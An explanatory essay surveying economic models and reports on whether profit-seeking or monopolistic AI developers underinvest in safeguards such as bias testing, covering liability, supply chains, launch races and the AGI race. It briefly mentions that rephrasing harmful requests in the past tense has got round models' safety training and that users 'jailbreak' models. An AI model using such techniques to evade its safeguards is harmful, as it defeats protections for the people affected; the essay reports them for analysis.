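# Profit and ethics in AI development: do profit-seeking or monopoly owners deploy more harmful systems?

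## What is claimed, and what would count as evidence

Private companies do most of the leading work in artificial intelligence (AI), which is unusual for a technology with both military and civilian uses. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, contrasts AI with nuclear energy, which private firms entered a decade after the US government built the bomb. Critics argue that companies that profit from AI spend too little on preventing bias and other harms, and that monopoly makes this worse. Others think ownership matters little compared with the rules a company has to obey. These are separate claims, and a single business decision is enough to show the difference between them.

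Suppose a firm is about to sell software that sorts job applications for employers. A late test shows that it wrongly rejects qualified applicants over fifty twice as often as younger ones. Fixing the fault means launching three months late. The delay would cost the firm $10 million in sales and wages, and would cost the employers waiting for the software $3 million in time they would have saved. Launching on schedule would cost the firm $4 million in later repairs and compensation, and would do a further $15 million of harm to rejected applicants that nobody makes good. (The figures are invented.)

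Counting only its own costs, the firm should launch, since launching costs it $4 million and waiting costs it $10 million. When everyone's costs are counted, launching costs $19 million and waiting costs $13 million. The $15 million of uncompensated harm from launching is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the firm that causes it. A safeguard is anything a developer spends money or time on to prevent harm, such as testing, bias correction, monitoring or a delayed release. A firm underinvests in safeguards when it spends less on them than would be best for everyone affected. The profit claim is that profit-seeking developers often face choices like this one and regularly choose to launch. Selling a product with a known fault does not by itself prove the claim. If the uncompensated harm were $5 million, launching would cost $9 million in all, less than the $13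 million cost of waiting, and the firm would be right to launch.

The monopoly claim concerns how those sums change when the firm has no serious rivals. Market power is a firm's ability to raise prices or lower quality without losing many customers. A monopoly is a market with one dominant seller, and an oligopoly is a market with a few large ones. A monopolist loses less by launching a faulty product, because employers who object have no other supplier. It also loses less by waiting, because most of the sales it misses in those three months will still be available afterwards. Competition increases both losses, and if each firm cuts safeguards because the others do, they can all end up with fewer safeguards than they would have chosen together. Economists call this a race to the bottom. The monopoly claim can therefore be false even where the profit claim is true.

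Ownership structure means who owns and controls a developer, which may be public shareholders, a founder, a nonprofit, a trust or a state. Some developers are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Directors with such a duty might take the applicants' $15 million into account and delay the launch. A regulator could get the same result from an owner who cares only about money by fining the firm $7 million for launching, which would raise its cost of launching to $11 million. Some people claim that ownership predicts responsible deployment better than regulation does, and others claim the reverse. Testing these claims requires comparing different owners under the same rules, or the same owners before and after a rule takes effect.

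### Bias, proxy targets and foreseen harm

The fault in the hiring software is a bias, meaning a systematic difference in a system's errors or decisions between groups of people that its task does not justify. Software that turns down applicants without a driving licence will reject more people from some groups than from others, but this is not a bias if the job is driving. People disagree about what a task justifies. Bengio (2025) warns in *International AI Safety Report*, a research survey by 96 experts that he chaired, that any definition of "biased" rests on questionable assumptions.

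Such faults often begin with a proxy target, a measurable quantity that developers train a system to predict or raise instead of what its users care about. An employer wants good future colleagues, but its data may record only whom past managers invited to interview. If those managers passed over older people, software trained to predict their choices will do so too. General-purpose models can have a similar problem, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the second edition of the safety report. Developers may train a model to predict the next word of a text when they want a product that gives accurate and helpful answers. In consumer products, a common proxy is engagement, meaning how often and how long people use a product. Companies measure it because it predicts revenue.

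The firm in the example knew about its fault because of a late test. Without that test, the same applicants would have suffered the same harm from a fault that nobody foresaw. That would be much weaker evidence for the profit claim, because careful developers miss things too. Bengio and colleagues note, for example, that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense has got round models' safety training. The difficult cases are in between, where a firm could have run a cheap test but did not. Skipping a test is as much a decision about safeguards as launching with a known fault, but it is harder to prove, because the evidence has to show what the test would have cost and whether anyone proposed it.

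### How concentrated AI is in late 2026

CNAS divides the AI industry into infrastructure (chips, data centres and cloud computing), foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) and the applications built on them. It finds "meaningful concentration" in infrastructure and foundation models.

Nvidia's chips supply about three-fifths of AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for its latest quarter, more than double that of a year before. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports a gross margin of 74.8 percent and net income of $65.3 billion on total revenue of $115.8 billion. Margins this high suggest market power, though gross margin excludes research and development, which is a large cost in chip design.

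Monopoly would still be too strong a word. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of chips it designed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that in October 2026 OpenAI said it planned to buy these chips, Oracle began offering them to its cloud customers, and Anthropic disclosed in a filing roughly $400 billion of computing commitments tied to them. All shares at this layer are estimates because, as Epoch AI cautions, chip companies mostly do not disclose exact sales.

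Three companies lead cloud computing, the renting out of data centres over the internet. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports that Amazon had 26 percent, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent of a market worth $168 billion in the third quarter. Their combined share was 61 percent, down from 62 percent a year earlier, so Google's gains came mostly at the expense of the other two. Newcomers such as SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI), Anthropic and CoreWeave have 2 or 3 percent each. These figures cover all kinds of computing. Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated and becoming more so. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

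Market concentration is harder to measure for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. According to figures in *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), OpenAI and Microsoft, which both sold OpenAI's models, received 69 percent of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023. The technical lead behind that share soon disappeared. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had produced models better than the original GPT-4, which had been unmatched a little over a year earlier. Several firms, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, still compete hard in this market, so it is better described as an oligopoly than a monopoly.

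Applications are more varied, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a small number of models underlie products in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can spread to everything built on it. "Monopoly" best fits some older products, above all web search. A US court ruled in 2024 that Google had unlawfully monopolised it.

### Whether AI markets will concentrate further

The economic case for expecting AI development to concentrate in a few firms starts with fixed costs. Training a frontier model is expensive (Korinek and Vipra cite $130 million for the computing behind Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023), but each further answer costs little, so the firm with the most customers has the lowest average cost. A firm can also spread the training cost over many markets, because the same model can plan holidays and check computer code. Spending on computing for leading models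 was roughly tripling each year, and if costs grow faster than revenues, fewer firms can survive.

Data and talent also favor large technology companies. Google and Meta can train models on material from their own platforms, while much of the web is closed to newcomers. Among US news sites, 79 percent had blocked OpenAI's data-gathering software. Researchers like to work where there is plenty of computing power, so entrants must pay a premium to hire them away. Korinek and Vipra also describe a feedback loop specific to AI, in which the laboratory with the best model uses it to build the next one faster and pulls further ahead. Large technology companies can also absorb rivals without formally buying them, as when Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI in 2024 alongside a $650 million licensing deal.

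Yet much of what the two economists observed suggested a competitive market. On a public leaderboard where users judge pairs of answers, a model that leads by Δ points should win a comparison with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)). OpenAI's top model led Google's by 37 points in November 2024, which gave it a 55 percent chance of winning. xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding, and Meta was giving its models away. Prices hardly covered the cost of running the models. This is close to Bertrand competition, in which rivals undercut each other until the price equals the cost of serving one more customer. Chatbot users also gain little when other people join, unlike members of a social network.

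That evidence is two years old, and a price war can end in a monopoly. Many digital platforms lost money for years before one or a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Korinek and Vipra leave open whether costs or expected revenues will grow faster, and the 2026 shares for chips and cloud do not settle the question. They also warn that competition could make AI less safe, because developers in a close race may cut corners on safety research to get ahead. They argue that if AI came to pose serious dangers, governments would have to sacrifice some competition for safety.

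### Market failure in the International AI Safety Reports

The two safety reports, whose advisers come from some thirty countries, give the fullest official statement of the profit claim. Bengio compares AI's harms to those of pollution and tobacco, which fall largely on society. The problem is worse because a firm pays for a safeguard now, while the harm it prevents may be years off and hard to estimate. When a product is costly to develop and cheap to distribute, the leader can also take most of the market, so a developer that could gain the lead by skimping on tests has a strong reason to do so.

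The evidence for this comes largely from other industries, such as early commercial aviation, where airlines with thin margins sometimes cut corners on safety procedures. According to the 2025 edition, "direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are currently lacking", so at that date the profit claim rested mostly on theory and analogy. Bengio also notes that a company that releases a risky model may lose its users' trust, which in the long run could outweigh the gain from being early.

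The 2025 edition also does not clearly support the monopoly claim. It attributes weak safeguards to fierce competition, but it also warns that if critical sectors come to depend on one AI company, a government may feel bound to rescue it from failure, and a company that expects rescue has less reason to avoid risk. Bengio calls the evidence for that effect mixed.

A year later Bengio and colleagues gave a clearer example of an externality. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the product's price doesn't reflect the harm to the victim. The law may not make the developer pay for that harm, because victims struggle to trace it to a particular design choice and responsibility is divided among model developers, application builders and users. Bengio and colleagues say only that companies "may not be sufficiently incentivised" to reduce harms. They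 also dropped bias from this edition's scope, so its remarks on market failure apply to bias only by extension.

Customers might provide some of the missing incentive. CNAS expects governments and businesses to be more averse to risk than consumers, who often know too little about a product to judge its safety. Customers' caution helps most when the buyer is also the person who would be harmed. In the hiring example, the business buying the software may be cautious, but the applicants it wrongly rejects did not choose the software and cannot switch to another product.

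### Kinds of evidence

Direct measurements of spending on safeguards are scarce, so anyone judging the three claims has to rely on indirect evidence, which varies in strength. Court cases need particular care because the allegations in a complaint differ from the findings in a judgment, and any conclusion about the whole industry drawn from either is an inference.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
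|---|---|---|
| Economic models | The conditions under which profit-seeking or monopoly reduces safeguards | Results depend on the assumptions |
| Experiments | Whether an incentive changes the choices of people or language models | Artificial settings, usually with low stakes |
| Outside audits (tests of a deployed system by people who do not work for its maker) | Whether a product treats groups differently | Cannot reveal what the maker knew |
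| Company records and lawsuits | What a company knew, and when | Cases reach court because something went wrong, so they are not typical |
| Comparisons between AI developers | Whether safeguards vary with ownership structure | Few developers, which differ in much besides ownership |
| Comparisons with public and nonprofit owners | Whether similar harms occur without a profit motive | Such owners do different work, and often buy their systems from private firms |
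| Studies of new rules | Whether the same owners act differently once the rules change | Other things change at the same time, and firms may comply only on paper |

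## Economic models of a single profit-seeking developer

The hiring firm in the earlier example knew about the fault before deciding whether to launch. Developers usually have only an estimate of the chance that a product will do serious harm, and they launch if that chance looks low enough. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, compare the risk a firm will accept with the risk that would be best for everyone affected. They begin with a monopolist and add a second firm only later, so a race between firms cannot cause any of the problems in their benchmark.

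### When a monopolist launches too early

The simplest version has one launch and no testing beforehand. If the product turns out to be safe, the firm earns a profit B and its customers gain a consumer surplus C, the difference between what the product is worth to them and what they pay for it. If it turns out to be unsafe, it does harm D. The firm pays part of this, its liability L, and other people bear the remaining D − L. Writing λ for the chance that the product is unsafe, the firm expects to gain from launching if (1 − λ)B is greater than λL, which means

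λ < B / (B + L).

For society the customers' gain counts too, and so does the whole of the harm. Launching is then worthwhile only if

λ < (B + C) / (B + C + D).

Suppose profit is 100, consumer surplus 50, liability 200 and external harm 800, so that D is 1,000. (These figures are invented, like those in the other worked examples below.) The firm launches if the chance of failure is below 100/300, or one in three. A launch benefits society on average only if that chance is below 150/1,150, or about 13 percent. The firm would therefore launch a product with a 25 percent chance of failure, even though its expected harm to society exceeds its expected benefit.

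Now reduce the external harm to 100 and leave the other figures alone. Society's threshold rises to 150/450, also one in three, and the firm makes the right decision while thinking only of itself. If the external harm is lower still, the firm is too cautious. With none at all, society would accept a 43 percent risk and the firm would still stop at 33. This happens because the firm ignores both the harm it does not pay for and the benefits it cannot charge for, and these push in opposite directions. They cancel out when

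(D − L) / L = C / B,

or in words, when external harm divided by liability equals consumer surplus divided by profit.

The same condition gives the liability at which the firm's choice would match the best choice for society. It is DB / (B + C), or 667 in the first example, less than the full harm of 1,000. The firm collects two-thirds of the benefit when the product works, so it should pay for two-thirds of the harm when the product fails. If it had to pay the full 1,000, it would refuse any risk above 9 percent and keep some worthwhile products off the market.

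The profit claim therefore holds in this model only when the harms the firm does not bear are large relative to the benefits it does not capture. The algebra does not show which products meet that condition. A cheap diagnostic tool that saved many lives might not, while a tool for making fake intimate images probably would.

The paper's full model has two periods, and the firm can spend the first one testing. The test never condemns a safe product, but it catches an unsafe one only some of the time. Launching at once reveals for certain whether the product is safe, and if it is not, the firm withdraws it after one period of harm. With the figures from the first example, a test that catches 90 percent of unsafe products and equal weight on both periods, the model gives these choices:

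| Chance that the product is unsafe | What the firm does | What would be best for society |
|---|---|---|
| Below 14% | Launches at once | Launch at once |
| 14% to 36% | Launches at once | Test, then launch if the test is clean |
| 36% to 60% | Tests, then launches if the test is clean | Test, then launch if the test is clean |
| 60% to 83% | Tests, then launches if the test is clean | Never launch |
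| Above 83% | Never launches | Never launch |

Between 14 and 36 percent, the firm skips a test that society would want it to run, and between 60 and 83 percent, it runs the test but relies too heavily on a clean result. If the external harm were 100, the two columns would agree throughout. If the test caught fewer than half of unsafe products, neither the firm nor society would want it run, because launching the product would provide more information. This last result assumes that harm stops when the firm withdraws the product, which is doubtful for a model that anyone can download and keep.

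Delay for testing is the only safeguard in this model. Choi and colleagues leave out spending on product safety, which they suggest as a subject for later work. They also assume that the firm and society agree about the risk. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, drop that assumption and study a single developer who is more optimistic than everyone else. Such a developer can launch a system it should hold back, even when the penalty is well chosen. Suppose the firm in the first example faces the correct liability of 667, and the true chance of failure is 20 percent, but the firm puts it at 10 percent. It launches, because 10 percent is below its threshold of 13 percent. A regulator could raise the penalty to offset the optimism, but it would have to know how optimistic the firm was, and firms don't disclose their beliefs.

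For this reason Guerreiro and colleagues find that taxes on harm generally fail. They propose that a regulator either allow release or require a trial with a limited number of users, then approve or withdraw the product based on the results. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2023) found that neither regulatory approval nor liability was enough alone, but that mandatory testing combined with liability was enough if tests were cheap.

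### Safeguards that protect the firm's own customers

A monopolist can also neglect safeguards that its own customers want. *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (Spence, 1975) attributes this to the limited information in prices. A firm that charges everyone the same price will improve its product if it can raise the price enough to cover the cost without losing sales. How far it can raise the price depends on the marginal buyer, the one who would leave first, whereas the improvement's value to society depends on the average buyer.

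Suppose a firm has 100 buyers and is considering a safeguard that would cost it 4 per buyer. Sixty buyers value the safeguard at 10 each, and the other 40, who include the marginal buyer, value it at 1 each. The safeguard is worth having because its total value is 640 and its total cost is 400. But the firm can raise its price by only 1 before it starts to lose customers. That increase would bring in only 100, so the firm doesn't add the safeguard.

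The firm could instead raise the price by 10 and lose the 40 buyers. It would earn 6 more from each of the remaining 60, or 360 in all, but its total profit would fall if it had been making more than 9 on each buyer it lost. Selling one version with the safeguard and one without would solve the problem, but only if the firm can supply the safeguard to some customers and not others. It can't do this with a bias correction that is part of a model's training, because the correction affects either all customers or none.

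A firm can also add a safeguard that costs more than it is worth to buyers. Suppose that 20 buyers who are close to leaving value the safeguard at 10, while 80 who would stay even at a much higher price value it at 1. The firm can add the safeguard, raise the price by 10 and collect an extra 1,000 at a cost of 400, although the safeguard is worth only 280 to the buyers. *Environmental Quality and Monopoly Pricing* (Amir, Gama and Maret, 2019) confirms that a monopolist may supply too much quality or too little. It also finds that a monopolist that cannot change its price always supplies too little, because it can earn money from an improvement only by attracting new buyers and cannot charge existing buyers more for it.

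Sibly (2003), in *Quality, Monopoly and Efficiency*, identifies another such case with the example of water supply. Households value high water pressure partly because it would help put out a fire, but that does not lead them to use more water. Under common assumptions about costs, a monopoly supplier provides less pressure than it should. Some AI safeguards look similar. People may care a good deal about how a chatbot would respond to them in a crisis, but that gives them little reason to use it more on an ordinary day.

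All this work on quality is about buyers who can judge how good the product is, so Spence's problem is in addition to the external harm in the launch model.

### Why liability may not close the gap

In the first launch example, the product caused 1,000 in harm and the firm paid 200. If courts made firms pay for all the harm they caused, the firm would be too cautious, and critics would have no grounds for complaint. But there are good reasons to expect the firm to pay closer to 200 than to the full 1,000.

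Many victims never make a claim. A rejected job applicant can't prove bias from one rejection, because the bias shows up only across thousands of decisions. Others know what happened to them but have lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. If only a fifth of the harm leads to successful claims, the firm's expected liability is 200, even when the law requires full compensation.

Claims that do reach court may fail. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal analysis of harm by AI agents, explains why negligence is hard to prove. A claimant has to show that the developer could have foreseen the harm, but autonomous agents can do harm in ways that are hard to predict. Under the rule in the English case *Bolam*, professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their colleagues accepts as proper. An industry that underinvests in safety as a whole could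 therefore set a low standard for itself. A developer might also argue that a user who "jailbroke" its model, getting round the safety training, broke the chain of causation. It would have to prove who the user was and that the jailbreak took place. It might also have to prove that its own safeguards were good enough, which would give developers some incentive to build them.

A firm may also lack the money to pay for the harm it causes. Its owners cannot lose more than the firm has, so a firm with assets of 200 will treat harm of 1,000 much as it would treat harm of 200. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies the idea to companies that sell automated legal help. Many are young and have limited funds, but they can serve thousands of users cheaply, so one systematic error could cost those users far more than the company owns.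 Many of these companies also limit their liability in their terms of service.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that limited assets weaken a rich company's precautions only against catastrophes. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, cites strong evidence from environmental law, including a study of drilling firms, that limited assets do weaken precautions. However, a nearly insolvent firm might otherwise lose the money it spends on safety to claimants, which makes precautions cheaper for it and could even lead it to take too many. This matters little when an accident is unlikely, so it offers no protection against rare disasters.

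Compulsory insurance is one remedy, because the firm then pays for the risk in advance through its premiums. If the insurer can observe the firm's precautions, safer firms pay less. A judgment-proof firm has no reason to buy this insurance voluntarily, because it would be paying to insure money it could never lose. Insurers may also be unwilling to sell it. Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies.

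### The case that profit pays for safeguards

Defenders of profit-seeking firms reply that unsafe products are bad for business because accidents damage a firm's reputation, drive away business customers and lead to lawsuits. On this view, a developer that plans far enough ahead will spend heavily on safety even if it doesn't care about ethics.

The model by Guerreiro and colleagues supports part of this reply. It separates the harm a product does to its users from the harm it does to everyone else. Someone who values a chatbot at $20 a month but expects it to do them $5 of harm will pay at most $15. The developer can raise the price by a dollar for each dollar of expected harm it removes, so it profits from removing harms that cost less than that to prevent. (All the users in this model are alike, so the marginal buyer is also the average one and Spence's problem disappears.) Harm to people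 who don't use the product doesn't affect the price in this way, and neither does harm that users fail to notice, such as harm from a design that exploits their cognitive biases.

Trout reaches a similar conclusion after reviewing economic work on accidents in general. When the victims are customers, market pressure encourages some of the same precautions as liability and can occasionally replace it. Reputation can make up for buyers' ignorance about safety, but precautions tend to be less adequate the less buyers can observe. Protecting outsiders depends far more on the law. A chatbot user who acts on bad advice can cancel a subscription, but a writer whose copyrighted work the chatbot reproduces may not be a customer at all. The evidence on customers is mixed. Some studies find that stricter liability did little to improve product safety, possibly because the market was already keeping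 products safe or because the lawsuits were ineffective.

In at least one prominent case, a developer chose to test before a wide release. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model to a limited release, called Project Glasswing. Guerreiro and colleagues note that when they first presented their economic model, people often thought it implausible that a firm would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society. The Mythos release is good evidence that profit-seeking firms sometimes delay, but it cannot show whether they delay enough. In the economic model, a developer may test voluntarily and still test less than it should, because it undervalues what the test might reveal about harm to outsiders.

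Business customers should be the most effective source of pressure on a developer to make its model safer, because a company that builds a product on someone else's model has its own reputation to protect. Their influence depends on how much they will pay for a safer model and how much of that money reaches the developer.

### How safety pays in an AI supply chain

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider of a large language model and several firms that build on it. Travel agencies, for example, might use the model to run customer service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses business or pays a fine. The provider, by assumption, loses nothing. Events then unfold in four steps:

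1. The provider decides how much to spend on making its model safer.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much to spend on further safety training for its own chatbot.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

Accidents become rarer as the amount of safety training data grows, but with diminishing returns. Tsoy writes an agency's cost per sale as

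a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β,

where n is the provider's safety data and k is the agency's own. The exponent ρ is less than one because general data suits an agency's business less well than data it collects itself. The term b sets how much accidents cost the agency, and β how quickly training reduces them. If β were one half, it would take four times as much effective data to halve the cost of accidents.

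The provider has a motive for safety because it bargains for a share of the net gain from using the model. Suppose each agency would save 100 by using the model but expects accidents to cost it 40, for a net gain of 60. If the two sides bargain as equals, the provider gets half of that gain, so its fee is 30 above the cost of running the model. Safety training that reduced the accident cost to 20 would raise the net gain to 80 and the fee to 40 above the running cost. The provider would earn 10 more from each agency, although it never pays for an accident.

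It would also leave half the benefit with the agencies. With five agencies, the training would prevent accidents costing 100, and the provider would gain 50. If the training cost 70, the provider would decline, even though the industry would be 30 better off. Each agency could pay an extra 5 and still benefit, and the combined 25 would more than cover the provider's shortfall of 20. But each agency bargains separately, after the provider has decided what to spend, so they don't make such a deal. Tsoy says only that the provider "may underinvest", partly because competition between the agencies affects what would be best for the industry.

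In this example the provider would go ahead if it had eight agencies as customers, because it would gain 80. It would also go ahead with five if it could claim four-fifths of each agency's gain. In Tsoy's general results, too, the provider invests at least as much in safety when it has more customers or more bargaining power. These results count against the assumption that a powerful supplier must be careless. The provider also invests more when it charges a subscription than when it charges by the amount of text the model processes, because charging by text makes each sale cost the agencies more and leaves the provider with a smaller share of the gain.

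Making the provider liable for accidents does not always increase spending on safety. If the law moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match, and nobody changes how much they spend on safety. Adding new liability on top of the old makes each accident more expensive, which encourages safety spending, but it also makes the whole business less profitable, which discourages it. The first effect is stronger when training can prevent most of the accidents.

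Tsoy's model excludes catastrophes, and its main measure of welfare leaves out harm to consumers that fines do not cover. An appendix adds that harm, but even then more spending on safety is not always justified. Safer models lower the agencies' costs, which increases sales and therefore the number of accidents that training cannot prevent.

In this model, the provider gains from safety only by preventing accidents that would have cost its business customers money. A travel agency hears from the people its chatbot misleads, but an employer whose software wrongly rejects older applicants may never hear from them. Unless they sue, the employer loses only the difference in value between the people it hired and those it might have hired. It will therefore pay little extra for software without the fault, so the provider can charge little extra for removing it.

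## Economic models of monopoly against competition

When the hiring firm has rivals, it loses more by launching with a known fault, but it also loses more by waiting, so competition could strengthen or weaken safeguards. Competition weakens safeguards in some economic models, strengthens them in others and usually makes no difference in one. The results differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about whether a safeguard costs a firm money or saves it money.

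### Misconduct that cuts costs

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argues that competition often spreads conduct that people blame on greed. In his account, business owners treat ethical conduct as a normal good, meaning they buy more of it as their income rises. Rivals who cut costs by behaving unethically can charge less, which lowers the market price and the ethical owner's income. That owner is then willing to give up less money to behave ethically.

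Suppose that refusing to employ children costs a factory owner $20,000 a year, and that the owner will give up at most a tenth of their income to avoid employing them. On an income of $300,000, that limit is $30,000, so the owner hires only adults. If rivals who employ children push the owner's income down to $150,000, the limit falls to $15,000 and the owner starts hiring children too, despite being no greedier than before.

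Shleifer applies this reasoning to child labour, corruption, executive pay, manipulated company accounts and the commercial activities of universities. Corruption shows most clearly that competition spreads such conduct only when it gives a firm an advantage over its competitors. A bribe that gets an importer out of paying a tariff lowers the importer's costs, so competitors must pay bribes too or lose business. A bribe for a permit the firm was already entitled to raises the firm's costs, so price competition does not spread it. By the same reasoning, competition should threaten an AI safeguard only if the safeguard is expensive or drives customers away.

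In Shleifer's account, market power can make a firm more ethical. He expects protests to work better on Nike, which earns extra profit from its name, than on companies without such profit. He doubts that markets punish misconduct by themselves, because a subcontractor that refuses to hire children may go bankrupt before shoppers start to care. Yet he thinks competition probably improves conduct in the long run, because it makes societies richer, and richer societies pay more for ethical behaviour, enforce their rules better and adopt less tribal ideas of what is ethical. He supports these claims with examples but does not measure how conduct changes as competition increases.

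### Races to launch first

A monopolist deciding whether to test a product need not worry that a rival will launch first. Choi and colleagues introduce this risk by adding a second firm to their launch model. Two firms that launch together split the market equally. A firm that launches early with a safe product keeps more than half of the market when the other arrives, perhaps because it has learned from its users' data or because its customers find switching inconvenient. The two products may also share faults, since many AI systems build on a few underlying models.

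Suppose that a safe product earns a monopolist 100 in each of two periods, while an unsafe one costs it 200 in liability. The product has a 40 percent chance of being unsafe, and a test would catch any fault. The monopolist would test first, because launching at once would bring an expected first-period profit of 60 and an expected liability of 80, a net loss of 20, and would reveal nothing that the test could not.

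If the firm has a rival, and their products are so similar that either both are safe or neither is, it still expects to lose 20 in the first period by launching early and alone. But there is a 60 percent chance that its product is safe, in which case it will hold a larger share of the market in the second period.

| Share the early firm keeps | Expected gain in later profit | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
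| 90% | 24 | Both launch at once |
| 80% | 18 | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| 60% | 6 | Both test first |

With a 90 percent share at stake, each firm launches regardless of what the other does, because the gain of 24 exceeds the loss of 20. Each ends up with half the market and a loss that both could have avoided. With an 80 percent share at stake, a firm waits if it expects its rival to wait. If it expects its rival to launch, it launches too, because the two firms then split the loss and each loses only 10. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the "fear of missing out".

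Similar technology makes a race more likely. If the two products' faults were unrelated, the chance that both were safe would fall from 60 to 36 percent. A firm would then gain less from entering the market before its rival, because a rival with an unsafe product leaves anyway. The gain in the top row of the table would drop from 24 to about 14, too little to make a firm launch alone.

Similarity can also have the opposite effect, because each firm can learn about its own product by watching the other's. Suppose the products are identical in safety, the chance of a fault is 45 percent, tests catch only three-quarters of faults and a firm that launches early keeps 60 percent of the market. If one firm launches and the other watches, the first expects to lose 2 over the two periods and the second expects to make 22. If both wait and rely on their own tests, each expects to make about 8. Neither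 firm therefore wants to launch first, although their combined profit would be 20 if one did and about 16 if neither did.

Choi and colleagues consider this a failure because they judge outcomes mainly by the two firms' combined profit. The people on whom the first firm tried out its product might disagree. When an unsafe product would do great harm to society, Choi and colleagues generally find it best for neither firm to launch early. Delay caused by free-riding can therefore reduce the firms' profits while protecting everyone else. A race has the opposite effect, and a monopolist is then more careful than competing firms. The main model omits price competition, which could lower profits and weaken the incentive to race.

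### The race to artificial general intelligence

The reward for being first may be far greater in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe. In their model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts some resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a greater risk of catastrophe.

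Once the market exceeds a critical size, firms in this model keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they can reduce the risk when there are few firms and increase it when there are many. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may favour regulation out of self-interest, because rules that bind everyone reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

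*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), written a year earlier by one of the three economists, reaches a different conclusion about large numbers of rivals. In its model, each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its system. Looser restrictions make the system more competitive, but beyond some unknown point they cause a disaster for everyone. The least careful developer sets the risk for all, so the others gain no safety by being stricter and loosen their restrictions to match. The risk is lowest with a single developer and highest with two, then falls with each additional rival.

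This happens because a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner in a crowded field. The benefit of loosening restrictions slightly is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of developers. That is 0.25 for two developers, 0.22 for three and 0.09 for ten. But each developer also has a smaller chance of winning the prize, so it has less to lose from a disaster and less reason to keep restrictions tight. Polborn's result therefore requires the prize to be small compared with the damage. It also assumes that imposing restrictions uses no resources, whereas in the later model safety takes resources that could have gone into speed.

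*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the risk of a disaster. The firms can race indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high.

In both of Polborn's models, a single developer leads to better outcomes than two, which contradicts the claim that monopolists deploy more harmful systems. But both models concern disasters that would also harm the developer. Few developers suffer much when their software wrongly rejects a job applicant, so we can learn little about bias from these results.

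### Why competition might make no difference

Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, prove that under certain conditions the strength of competition has no effect on how ethically a firm behaves. In the simplest version, a firm chooses its price and its level of safeguards to make the following as large as possible:

(p − c(a) + αW(a)) · D(p + φ(a))

The symbols mean:

- a is the level of safeguards, such as the amount of bias correction in a product.
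- p is the price, and c(a) is the cost of supplying one customer.
- W(a) is the effect on society of each sale. For a harmful product it is negative, and it rises towards zero as safeguards improve.
- α is the weight the firm's owner puts on that effect compared with profit. It is zero for an owner who cares only about money.
- φ(a) is the value, in money, of what a customer loses because of the safeguards. If customers like the safeguards, φ falls as a rises.
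- D is the number of customers, which depends on p + φ(a), the price plus the nuisance. The stronger the competition, the more customers leave when this total rises.

At the best price, a small change in price makes no difference to the total. Writing a prime for the effect of a small increase, this means

D + (p − c + αW)D′ = 0.

At the best level of safeguards, a small change in safeguards makes no difference either:

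(αW′ − c′)D + (p − c + αW)D′φ′ = 0.

The condition for the price says that (p − c + αW)D′ equals −D. Putting −D into the condition for safeguards gives (αW′ − c′ − φ′)D = 0, and dividing by D leaves

αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a).

The firm adds safeguards until the value its owner places on the harm one more safeguard would prevent equals what that safeguard would add to production costs plus the nuisance it would cause the customer. This condition does not depend on D, and competition affects the firm only through D, so competition does not affect the level of safeguards.

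For example, suppose two firms have 1,000 customers each, and a safeguard would make the product worth $2 less to every customer. The firm with few rivals makes $200 per customer and would lose 10 of them, while the firm with many rivals makes $20 per customer and would lose 100. Each would lose $2,000. Either could instead keep all its customers by cutting its price by $2, which would also cost $2,000. The two firms therefore have the same financial reason to omit the safeguard, because competition makes customers more likely to leave but reduces the profit from each one.

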